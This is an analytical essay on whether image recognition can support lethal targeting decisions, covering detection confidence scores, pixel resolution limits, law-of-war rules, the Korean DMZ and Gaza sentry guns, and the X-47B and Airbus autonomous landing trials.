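# Image recognition and the decision to kill: sentry guns, autonomous aircraft and drones

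## What a camera shows and what a decision to kill requires

Image recognition software finds objects in pictures and labels them. Phones use it to sort photographs, and some cars use it to brake for pedestrians. Armed forces use it to find vehicles, aircraft and people in images from cameras and heat sensors, and they call it automatic target recognition. Usually a person looks at the marked object on a screen and decides what to do. Some weapons instead fire based on the software's match.

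The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that watches over the laws of war, has followed these weapons for more than a decade. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack a target without a person, and another 50 used target recognition to advise a person who then decided. Most of the 49 shot at incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, using fairly simple hand-written rules. They operated under human supervision, at sea or around bases where few civilians go. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, describes artificial intelligence moving quickly into targeting and the range of targets widening.

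The widening matters because a missile diving at a ship is a fair target whoever launched it, while a person standing in a field may or may not be. A lethal judgement is the decision that a weapon may strike this person or object, here and now. A picture can fail to support that judgement because it lacks detail or context. If the object is too small, dark or blurred to identify, a better lens or sensor would help. But even when the object is clear, the facts that settle whether anyone may attack it, such as whose side a man is on or where he is going, may not be in the picture.

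### What makes a weapon autonomous

The best-known definition comes from a US Department of Defense directive, which describes an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage means to attack. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote this definition as the model of what they call the standard view. Sari (2026) points out that the directive's glossary defines an operator as a human, so a second computer that approved the first one's choices would not count as one.

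According to the ICRC, once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a target profile, the set of features that stands for a target. The person who switched it on therefore does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the definition, and its target profile is enough weight on the plate. A drone that only flies itself around obstacles does not fit, and neither does one that holds its aim on a vehicle that a pilot chose as the target.

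Lundgren and Wood object that a class ranging from landmines to missile interceptors is too broad for most arguments about it. They suggest keeping the short definition as a base and adding qualifiers for each purpose. For image recognition, the most important qualifier is whether the profile describes a machine or a human body.

Governments have been working on a definition of their own under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations meeting transcript. Its working description covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening, resulting in loss of life. According to another United Nations transcript, which is automatic and unofficial, the chair read the text as applying to what a system can do, regardless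 of what it was designed for. Even if an army chooses a class of targets in advance, such as tanks in a valley, a drone sent to attack them is still within the description if its software picks the tank. The text treats a group of targets differently if the attackers have determined it themselves, such as a particular formation. Lundgren and Wood find the wording too broad, since a gun that only shoots down missiles can also kill someone when the debris lands on a house.

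People also classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part after activation. A sentry gun with an off switch is hard to classify. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, puts it out of the loop, on the grounds that the gun picks and shoots its targets alone and that no human can monitor and react at its speed. The entry uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, whereas the Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human input. The Pentagon's definition is more useful because an off switch does not change how the weapon selects its target.

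The ICRC said in 2019 that a person on the loop needs three things to be effective: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means to intervene, such as a radio link. Jamming can cut the link, and a fast enough weapon leaves too little time. Even an operator who has all three may trust the machine's output over his own doubts, a habit psychologists call automation bias. He may also feel less responsible because a machine stands between him and the victim.

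### From pixels to a label

Most current recognition models learn from examples. People draw a rectangle around each object of interest in many thousands of pictures and label it from a fixed list, such as person, truck or tank. The model receives each picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a heat camera and three per pixel for a colour camera. The model, usually a neural network, multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable factors called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the output does too. A training program then measures the error between each output and the human label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller.

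After enough rounds of training, the early layers respond to edges and patches, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a wheel or a head above shoulders. No one gives the model a description of a truck. It learns whatever regularities separated trucks from everything else in the training pictures, which may include some that no one intended, such as the road under the truck.

In use, the model receives a new frame and returns a set of boxes. For each box it computes a raw value for every label on the list, and a common formula turns the raw values z into scores that add up to one:

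p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the raw values are 4 for "person", 1 for "animal" and 0 for "background". Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which give scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The program discards overlapping duplicates and then applies a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it keeps this box and labels it a person. The detection is shown on a screen as a coloured rectangle, but it can also lead an autonomous weapon to fire.

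The 0.936 is a confidence score that measures how much better the patch of image fits the learned pattern for "person" than the patterns for the other labels on the list. It does not measure the chance that the person is a lawful target, because "lawful target" was not on the list. Published accuracy figures, including those for the Pentagon's recognition programme Project Maven, have the same limit because they measure how often the system's labels match human labels.

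Engineers choose the threshold, and their choice trades one error for another. If they lower it, the system misses fewer people but produces more false positives, such as marking a bush as a person. Raising it does the reverse. An operator who sees a false positive on a screen can look again, but a weapon that fires on the label with the same error rate can destroy or kill whatever it hits.

### How much detail a picture needs

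In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, measured how much detail observers needed to detect, recognize and identify a target. He had them look through night-vision equipment at scale models of trucks, tanks, a howitzer and a standing soldier. He measured detail as the number of pairs of dark and light bars the equipment could resolve across the target's smaller dimension. To succeed half the time, observers needed on average one pair to notice that something was there (detection), four to tell its class (recognition) and 6.4 to tell which kind it was (identification). A digital camera needs at least two pixels per pair, one for each bar, so the equivalent minimums are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

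If a camera's image is 640 pixels wide and its lens covers an angle of 10 degrees, the picture spans a width of 2d × tan(5°) at a distance d. At one kilometre that is 175 metres, or 0.27 metres per pixel. A standing person half a metre wide is about two pixels across and six or seven high, or about a dozen pixels in all. By Johnson's measure, an observer might notice a speck. With a 1-degree lens at the same distance, the picture spans 17.5 metres, each pixel covers 2.7 centimetres and the same person is 18 pixels wide.

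Running the sum backwards gives the greatest distance at which a person half a metre wide still covers enough pixels:

| Task | Pixels across the person | 10-degree view | 1-degree view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | about 910 m | about 9.2 km |
| Recognition | 8 | about 230 m | about 2.3 km |
| Identification | 13 | about 140 m | about 1.4 km |

These distances are optimistic. They ignore haze, vibration and darkness, and a one-in-two chance of success is a poor basis for opening fire. Johnson also tested human observers, and software has its own limits with small objects. The table still shows that detail is a problem engineers can solve with a longer lens, more pixels or a drone that flies closer, though they lose coverage. The 1-degree view takes in a tenth of the width and a hundredth of the area.

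The man may be holding a long object, such as a rifle or a spade. The body of a rifle is perhaps seven centimetres deep, so even the 1-degree lens renders it as two or three pixels at one kilometre. That is enough to notice the object but not to tell which it is. A view three times narrower would render the rifle's body at nearly eight pixels, which might be enough to identify it. Even if the image shows a rifle, the man could be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a fighter on his way to surrender, and all three can look the same whether the image shows them at 18 pixels or 1,800.

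### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war, sets conditions that an attacker must meet before each attack. The ICRC examines how these conditions apply to autonomous weapons. It is also campaigning for a treaty against some of these weapons, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits already follow from existing law. Most of the rules are old and widely accepted, and for each one we can ask what a picture could contribute.

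Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so a good picture of one mostly settles whether it is a lawful target. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and only while an attack on them would bring a definite military advantage. If an army borrows a civilian vehicle to drive soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards, though it looks the same throughout. The ICRC adds that a weapon with a profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers use may just as well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

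A picture contributes less when it shows people. A uniform is visible, given enough pixels, but in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) told delegates in Geneva that fighters in present-day wars mostly do not wear one. Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied artificial intelligence since the 1980s, also saw a deeper problem, which is that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The law does not provide one, because Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant. Learning from examples does not solve this, because someone would have to label the training pictures "civilian" and "combatant" with only the pictures to go by.

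A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities also loses protection, but only while doing so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them, but if he means to give them to the enemy, he is taking a direct part and soldiers may attack him during the theft. Video of the theft would look the same in both cases.

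A camera is most useful for the rule on people hors de combat, those who are out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A sensor can record raised hands, a dropped rifle or a motionless body, but these signs are easy to misread. A soldier laying down his weapon can make similar movements to one about to shoulder it. Wounded men gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. A person's status can also change within seconds, so a correct reading of one frame may be out of date by the time the weapon fires. The ICRC argues that if a weapon cannot recognise even a clear surrender, some ways of using it could break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

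If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that he is. The Protocol binds only states that have joined it, and Turkey put on record in Geneva that it has not, as the United Nations transcript shows. A recognition model's score measures confidence in the label, however high engineers set the threshold. An image can be labelled "person" with 99 per cent confidence while it remains unclear whether that person is a civilian.

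Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. A camera may show some of what would be harmed, such as bystanders, a market stall or a school bus. It does not show people inside a building or later harm that the attacker can foresee, such as the effects of damage to critical civilian infrastructure. It does not show the military advantage at all. Destroying a radar may bring little advantage on its own but a great deal as one step in an assault on a whole air-defence system, and only someone who knows the plan can tell how much.

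Finally, the duty of precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must use information from all sources reasonably available, so an excellent image may not be enough if a call to a nearby unit would have revealed that the house was full of children.

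### Where the missing context could come from

An autonomous weapon makes these tests harder to meet because the commander must assess its strikes before it detects a target. The ICRC reasons that the commander must make the legal assessment when activating the weapon, for every strike it might make across the whole area and period. At that moment the commander may know the plan, the position of the front and the reports from the village, but has not seen the object that will trigger the weapon. When the sensors later record that object, the weapon has only their readings and a profile written beforehand. For this reason the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people. However, the states that met in November 2026 agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument, with no mandate to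 negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

People also get these judgements wrong, and the ICRC acknowledges that they are hard for humans. A drone pilot who has only the video feed is missing the same facts as the software, so the gap between detail and context does not depend on what machines can understand. The ICRC made a stronger claim in 2019, that machines "have no understanding of meaning or context". That claim is less convincing now that vision-language models, which take images and text together, can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Such a model might well name a uniform or suggest that a man with raised hands is surrendering. But a picture of the side of a truck does not show where the truck is going, and a model that gives a destination is guessing unless it has another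 source.

Suchman thinks a machine could not do the job even if it had the other sources. She argues that military rules always need interpretation on the spot, while a machine's designers must specify unambiguously when it should act. Learned models weaken this argument, since nobody specifies their patterns by hand. She replies that they still depend on data in a specified format, which is true but does not show that the right data could never be enough. Her argument about the burden of proof is more convincing. She says those who want to field such a weapon should have to demonstrate that it reliably separates lawful from unlawful human targets, and in 2016 she found no research result that demonstrated this.

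People can also supply context in advance, for example with a list of names. If intelligence officers have already decided that a particular man is a lawful target, facial recognition only has to find him. Suchman notes that this works only for people already in a database, and that the usual substitute, a profile of suspicious features, is prone to false positives. A facial match also doesn't show whether the man has since been wounded or has surrendered.

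The other way is for an army to clear a strip of land, mark it and warn everyone to stay out. A person's presence there is then more informative than it would be in a village street, so a weapon that can only detect people may seem adequate. Suchman doubts that this will help in many wars, because combat zones have become fluid and contested. Even where everyone respects the boundary, a person crossing it at night could be a deserter coming to surrender.

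## Sentry guns that detect movement: the Korean border and Gaza

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is a strip of closed land four kilometres wide and about 250 kilometres long. Soldiers have watched it from both sides since 1953. In September 2006 South Korea's Commerce Ministry unveiled a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin had developed with Korea University. It stands in one place and carries cameras, a loudspeaker, a microphone and a machine gun. The commerce minister said it could replace soldiers in front-line units, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) explains that this appealed to the army because guarding the zone takes a great many conscripts, and there would be fewer of them with birth rates projected to fall.

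South Korea halted its plans to replace human guards along parts of the zone after a year-long test of electronic sensors and armed robots ended in autumn 2007. *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), from the military news site StrategyPage, says the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. The army tried again in June 2010, installing a sentry robot at a guard post in the central section of the border, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010).

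### One encounter with the SGR-A1

A heat camera and a low-light camera scan the zone at night, and software checks their images for movement and human shapes. Samsung Techwin's sales brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, describes two camera units that work independently. When the first detects a person, the second locks on and follows him, measuring his distance with a laser, while the first keeps searching for others.

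An alarm then sounds in a command centre. An operator there looks at the video and talks to the man through the robot's loudspeaker, according to Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border*. The robot can also ask for a password. If he does not give it, the next steps are an alarm, rubber bullets and then live rounds, according to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*. The Register doubted in 2007 that the robot could warn anyone, but the ministry's announcement had already mentioned the alarm and the password.

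Redmond Magazine's *S. Korea Unveils Armed Robot Guards* (2006) reported the ministry as saying that the robot could use the password to identify an enemy from up to 10 metres away. The machine gun has a range of 800 metres. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second would need more than nine minutes to get from the edge of that range to where he can give the password. Until then, the operator has only the picture and whatever the man shouts back to go on.

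Agence France-Presse also reports that the operator's instructions allow him to order the gun to fire if he cannot identify the intruder. This reverses Protocol I's presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

The figures for the robot's detection range come from officials, the manufacturer and writers who repeat their claims. In 2006 the ministry said the robot could tell people from vehicles at two kilometres by day and one at night. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives two miles by day and one by night for spotting a target, and the Tribune-Review's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* gives 2.5 miles. These figures need not conflict, because detecting an object takes far fewer pixels than identifying it. But the South Korean test that ended in 2007 is a reason to treat them as marketing claims. Rain, undergrowth and people trying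 to hide all make detection harder.

### Who fires

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could also fire without an operator. In 2007 Samsung Techwin told *Popular Science* that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 the company's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes both statements but doubts them. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot", and Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot was able to make it. He also cites several news organisations and a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research, all of which described a fully automatic mode.

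Yoo's wording is weak evidence, since engineers say "should" both about things their product can do and about things it cannot. The news reports may also have copied one another. The Firearm Blog wrote in 2010 that the robots being tested could shoot without human intervention. The same post reproduced part of a Samsung Techwin patent for an "Automatic shooting mechanism and robot", but the passage is about tireless guards and fast, accurate shooting, and does not establish who gives the order to fire.

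There is better evidence that a person fired the gun in practice. The brochure describes "remote operation" of the weapon by an operator who pins an intruder down while soldiers are on their way. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to present this one favorably, described the robot as a precursor to them that fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green fairly replies that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press about killer robots. So the gun may have had an automatic mode that the army did not use. Such a mode would have taken little work to build, because the software already found and followed the person and only had to send a signal to the trigger.

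Something close to that happened with a second South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DoDaam, advertises that it detects people at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 at night, and offers it with a heavy machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-aircraft missiles. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study for the Geneva Academy, reports that the original version could fire by itself. Because this made DoDaam's clients uneasy, an operator now has to unlock the gun before it can shoot. Her source is Parkin's *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep* (2015), a BBC Future article for which DoDaam's engineers told him they regarded the human step as temporary. A less worried customer could presumably ask for the original version.

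The Israeli army chose to have a human operator from the start. Its Sentry-Tech system, called Roeh-Yoreh ("Sees-Fires") in Hebrew, consists of machine guns on fixed mounts along the Gaza fence, with cameras and other sensors that feed a control room. Citing a 2007 report in *Jane's Defence Weekly*, Brehm writes that an operator pulls the trigger and can fire at something the sensors have found only after checking it through the weapon's own camera. According to another of her sources, the eventual aim was a closed loop with no human in it. Brehm concluded in 2017 that armies had already deployed sentry guns with some autonomy, but that none was selecting and attacking targets without direct human intervention.

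### How the place replaces the judgement

Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, Velez-Green writes, and Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes the same presumption. The software therefore only has to tell a person from a deer or a truck, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. The password is a partial exception, but it only separates people who know it from people who do not. Brehm reports that DoDaam's engineers hope to recognise enemies by their uniforms one day, which suggests that the Super aEgis II could not do so when she wrote.

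In an invasion, the presumption would be right about nearly everyone. In quiet years, few people enter the zone, and there is less reason to assume most are attackers. Velez-Green argued in March 2015 that the DMZ holds no civilians and that most North Korean refugees have to leave through China. In June of that year, Brehm notes, a North Korean soldier walked across the zone and defected. In the tests that ended in 2007, refugees were among the people the sensors were supposed to find.

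An SGR-A1 would have detected the 2015 defector as a person moving south, just as it would a commando on a raid. It could distinguish them only by what they did next. Velez-Green says the robot can recognise a surrender if the person drops his weapon and raises his hands, and a photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows a soldier acting this out in a test. To see the gesture, the camera has to resolve an arm about 10 centimetres thick. If that takes two pixels, the 640-pixel camera from the previous section could do it at about 180 metres with the 10-degree lens and at about 1.8 kilometres with the 1-degree lens. With the 10-degree lens, the gun could hit the man at more than four times the distance at which the camera could show his raised arms. A zoom lens solves this problem, but better optics will not help if the defector does not know that a camera has found him and so has no reason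 to raise his hands yet.

Civilians have also entered the zone. Brehm records that in 2009 a South Korean wanted for assault crossed it to the north. A gun on the southern side would have detected a man hurrying away from it in a place where nobody is allowed to be. He had no password and, since he was running from the police, may well have ignored a shout to stop. He was no threat to the guards, but his heat and movement would have matched the profile as well as a raider's.

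A badly wounded soldier is hors de combat, so it is illegal to attack him, but he may be unable to raise his arms or answer a challenge. The SGR-A1's sequence of alarm, rubber bullets and gunfire is meant for people who can respond. A motion detector may miss the wounded soldier if he lies still, and if he crawls, his movement may resemble an infiltrator's. An operator who watched for several minutes could notice that he was dragging a leg and send a patrol with a stretcher.

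The system has better safeguards for friendly patrols. Friendly soldiers can use the loudspeaker and microphone to deactivate the weapon as they approach, SlashGear reports. Commanders also know where their patrols are supposed to be. The danger is greatest when something has gone wrong, such as when a patrol gets lost, loses its radio or uses an expired password. These problems are common in an army. An operator can phone the next guard post to ask who is out there and get context that a camera can't provide.

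However, an operator does not help much if he is ordered to act on the same presumption. Brehm writes that soldiers around the Gaza fence were allegedly allowed to fire at anybody who entered certain areas on the Palestinian side, which were not clearly marked or fenced. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights reported attacks on people up to about 1.5 kilometres inside the fence, and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem estimated in 2011 that the land too dangerous to enter was about 35 per cent of Gaza's farmland. A person who looks at a clear image of a farmer and fires because of where the farmer is standing has not made a judgement about the farmer, so a sentry gun with the same rule would do no worse.

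The Korean zone suits such a rule much better than Gaza does, because fences and decades of warnings keep almost everyone out. But in both places, the argument for shooting depends on how well the land has been closed off, which the gun's sensors cannot check.

### Guns and mines

The usual argument for sentry guns is that guard duty is dull and people do it badly. We Are The Mighty's *Robot machine guns guard DMZ* repeats a remark by Samsung's spokesman that soldiers fall asleep and lose concentration. Velez-Green adds fear and the desire for revenge. A machine has none of these weaknesses, and an operator in a distant control room can take longer to decide because he is not in danger. These points all seem right, and they all apply to a gun that waits for an operator, which Velez-Green says would greatly improve South Korea's watch on the border.

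He argues that the gun should fire by itself because waiting for a person is too slow. Several groups could attack at once and overwhelm operators who each control several guns, and a sniper could escape while an operator waits for permission to fire. He thinks a gun that a person only supervises would deter North Korea better and make war less likely. The Register pointed out in 2007 that artillery, tanks or even the weapons of a single company of soldiers would easily destroy fixed machine guns, which makes them more of a tripwire than a defence. If so, automatic firing adds little against a full invasion, when almost everyone in the zone is a lawful target, and its mistakes are most likely during smaller crossings in peacetime.

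Velez-Green says the sensors cannot tell combatants from non-combatants. He wants such guns used only in places that civilians can't reach, and with a switch that lets the operator turn the gun off. He concedes that the switch would probably not save the first innocent people, because the operator would not see the error coming. In the Korean zone, where defectors may come alone, there may be no one else for the switch to save.

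Brehm raises a different objection, based on human rights law. Outside combat, police or border guards may shoot to kill only if someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. When a robot replaces the guards and no guard is in danger, one of the main justifications for killing an intruder disappears. The law of war is more permissive, since it allows an army to attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if they aren't threatening anyone at that moment. Which body of law applies at a tense border in peacetime can be disputed, and someone has to decide based on the political situation. Whoever sets a gun in advance to fire at anyone who crosses has already assumed that the law of war applies.

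The closest precedent for a weapon that fires at whoever crosses is the landmine, which the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon. A mine reacts to weight and the SGR-A1 to a warm, moving human shape inside a boundary, but neither distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The gun is better than a mine in that it can warn people, its owner can switch it off, and it does not stay in the soil for decades after the war. A gun that needs an operator's command should not count as a mine at all. If it fires by itself, though, it covers far more ground than a mine. A mine harms someone who steps on it or is close by, whereas a gun with a range of 800 metres and a half-circle field of fire covers about one square kilometre.

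In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a minefield that Turkish security forces had laid around their station, on a village's grazing land. The forces had put up a fence and warning signs and told the villagers about the mines, but a boy called Erkan Erol followed his sheep in and lost a leg. The court accepted that Turkey had laid the mines to protect its forces and had not meant to endanger him. It still found a violation of his right to life, because the fence and signs were clearly not enough to keep out civilians, including children. Brehm infers that if a sentry gun reacts to everyone, its users have to keep out everyone they may not lawfully kill.

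East Germany had closed its border much more thoroughly. It had told its people where the forbidden zones were and built barriers to keep them out, but the court still held that its mines and automatic firing devices flagrantly infringed human rights. Its reasons included the devices' indiscriminate effect and the orders to border guards to "annihilate" anyone who crossed. The border also existed to stop people leaving their own country, so the ruling does not apply straightforwardly to a border that faces an enemy army. A case from Cyprus is closer to the Korean situation. A Cypriot guard had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his Turkish counterpart, and the court held that the authorities still had to judge whether lethal force was absolutely necessary, even though he wore an enemy uniform. A rule based only on place makes no exception for such a greeting.

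### Sentry guns since the trials

The later record of the SGR-A1 is unclear. In 2015, Parkin called Samsung's turret defunct, while Velez-Green wrote that several units were reportedly operational. The Super aEgis II was on the border by 2011, when StrategyPage described unmanned towers whose human operators controlled whether the guns could fire.

In an exchange of fire in May 2020, four bullets from a North Korean heavy machine gun hit a concrete South Korean post. The South Koreans ordered a Super aEgis II in a nearby tower to shoot back, but it failed to fire, for reasons that StrategyPage (2020) calls unexplained. The same report says the gun can fire automatically at people trying to cross, but that operators in a control centre more often fire it remotely. In Brehm's account, an operator must always unlock the gun. StrategyPage and Brehm differ on whether the South Korean army has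 ever allowed automatic firing, but both say the gun is capable of it, as does IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*

The North Korean soldiers had apparently fired by accident. Even perfect sensor recordings of the flash, the sound and the impacts could have failed to show this. A gun that answered fire automatically would have shot back as if it were under attack, on a border where an exchange of shots could escalate into something much worse.

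South Korea still has soldiers on the border. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (June 2026) describes a border that has long depended on infantry, with unmanned gun towers that date from about 2010. Parts of the article repeat the site's 2011 report almost word for word, so it is weak evidence about who authorises fire today. The fullest recent account is still the one from 2020, in which operators work from a control centre. South Korea has also developed a surveillance robot that runs along a rail at five metres a second. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that it can detect an object 30 centimetres across at more than a kilometre by day and more than 200 metres at night, and that it alerts a control centre or calls out a warning. Janes mentions cameras and sensors but no gun. A robot like this gives the army the tireless watch that Samsung promised, but leaves any shooting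 to soldiers who have had a chance to find out who is there.

The Guardium is an unmanned Israeli vehicle that follows programmed routes with video and heat cameras. The Associated Press described it in 2008 as an armed patrol robot, and Brehm wrote in 2017 that Israel was using it along the borders with Gaza and Lebanon. An army can fence the ground in front of a fixed gun, put up signs and learn who tends to come there. If the gun moves, someone has to close off each new stretch of land before the gun arrives, or its operators have to judge each person it encounters.

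## Aircraft that take off, fly and land by themselves

An aircraft can cross hundreds of kilometres of land that nobody has closed off, and software can now fly it without a pilot. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet, landed on an aircraft carrier with nobody on board and nobody steering it from the ship. Landing on a moving deck is one of the hardest things navy pilots do, but the X-47B's success did not show that software would soon take over the rest of their job, including choosing targets.

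### The X-47B's carrier trials

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs so the Navy could test whether an unmanned jet can operate from a carrier. On 14 May 2013 a catapult launched one from the USS George H.W. Bush, according to the *UCAS demo timeline* by the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). Three days later an X-47B touched down on the deck and took off again, according to NAVAIR's *X-47B accomplishes first ever carrier touch-and-go aboard CVN 77*.

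On 10 July an X-47B flew for 35 minutes from Patuxent River in Maryland to an aircraft carrier, where its tailhook caught an arresting wire on the deck. The wire brought it from about 145 knots to a stop in less than 350 feet (107 metres), according to a Navy text published by gCaptain. Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B's First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013) reports that the crew launched it again and it landed a second time, catching a different wire.

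After another launch, the aircraft was four miles from the deck when one of its three navigation computers developed a fault. Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) reports that the computers constantly check one another. When two of them detected the fault in the third, the aircraft pulled up by itself and waited for instructions. The test team sent it to a NASA airfield on Wallops Island, which was closer than its home base.

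The Navy tried again on 15 July with the other X-47B. *Drone Aborts Fourth Carrier Landing Attempt* (2013) reports that officials called off the landing before the aircraft reached the ship, because of what the Navy called a minor problem with test instruments. FlightGlobal (2013) concluded that the programme would miss its stated goal, while NAVAIR declared the demonstration complete. NAVAIR counts 16 approaches to the ship: nine touch-and-goes, two arrested landings and five planned wave-offs, in which the aircraft breaks off and climbs away. These add up to 16, so the count apparently leaves out the approach that failed on 10 July.

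In November the Navy moved the trials to a second carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt, and flew in stronger winds of 28 to 36 knots. USNI News (2013) reports two landings and six touch-and-goes on 9 November. The aircraft landed again the next day, after a communications fault delayed the launch by about two hours. Five carrier landings are a small sample, but before the July landings the Navy had also made more than 160 approaches and six arrested landings on shore, plus thousands in simulation.

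### How the aircraft located the ship

A pilot coming in to land looks at the deck. The X-47B used satellite navigation, with precise GPS receivers on both the ship and the aircraft and a radio link between them. An ordinary GPS reading can be several metres off, but two receivers a few miles apart have nearly the same error. It cancels out when a computer subtracts one position from the other:

(aircraft + error) − (ship + error) = aircraft − ship

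The computer needs only this difference to steer towards the deck. From about five miles out, it processed the ship's position and the deck's motion more than 100 times a second, according to Reinken and Stevens's newspaper graphic *No pilot, no problem*. At 145 knots, or 75 metres a second, the aircraft moved less than a metre between updates. It also carried accelerometers, gyroscopes and altimeters to measure its motion and height. Some of its other hardware was classified, according to Popular Science's *I Am Warplane*, so a camera may have played a part. But NAVAIR credits the landings to satellite navigation, flight controls, software and data networks, and doesn't mention image recognition.

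The Navy also had to change the ship. A landing signal officer normally guides pilots by voice and visual signals, and an unmanned aircraft could not reliably respond to either. According to NAVAIR's *Navy UCAS achieves milestone aboard Eisenhower*, engineers therefore connected the officer's equipment to the aircraft through a digital network. In July 2011 they tested the system on an F/A-18 with a pilot on board for safety. A later proposal, Navy SBIR's *Carrier Automated Beacon Landing Enhancement (CABLE)*, puts a camera on the aircraft but also adds beacon lights to the ship for the camera to find.

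### Landing with a camera

Many airports have an instrument landing system, which sends out radio beams that an airliner can follow down to the runway. Airbus tested whether an aircraft could use a camera and image recognition instead. On 18 December 2019, a test aircraft at Toulouse made eight automatic take-offs in four and a half hours, using image recognition in place of the ground equipment. Two pilots and three engineers were on board, according to Airbus (2020). Airbus (2020) reported that the project ended in June 2020 after more than 500 flights. About 450 of these only collected video for the algorithms. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested whether the aircraft could fly autonomously.

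*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes related work at Acubed, an Airbus research unit. A neural network draws a box around the runway and estimates the distance to it, as well as how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the correct path and how far above or below it. The team collected training images by flying approaches in a flight simulator. They deliberately flew some approaches crooked so that the images would include the errors the network would later have to measure.

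An aircraft can calculate its distance from a runway using a camera image because the runway's real size is known. With the 10-degree lens from the first section, each pixel covers 0.27 metres at one kilometre and about 1.4 metres at five. A runway 45 metres wide, a common size at large airports, is about 33 pixels across at five kilometres, while a person is about a third of a pixel across. When the runway is 66 pixels across, the aircraft is 2.5 kilometres away.

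The system in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from the runway's four corners in an image. The corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, three each. The two extra coordinates make it possible to check the corners the network found, because if it has misplaced one, there may be no position from which a real runway would look like that.

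Runways also stay in place, and an approaching aircraft has a rough estimate of their position. Airports paint large white markings on them and light them at night so that pilots can see them. Researchers often simplify the task further. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), for example, assumes clear daylight and only one possible runway, which is fully visible and has distinctive markings.

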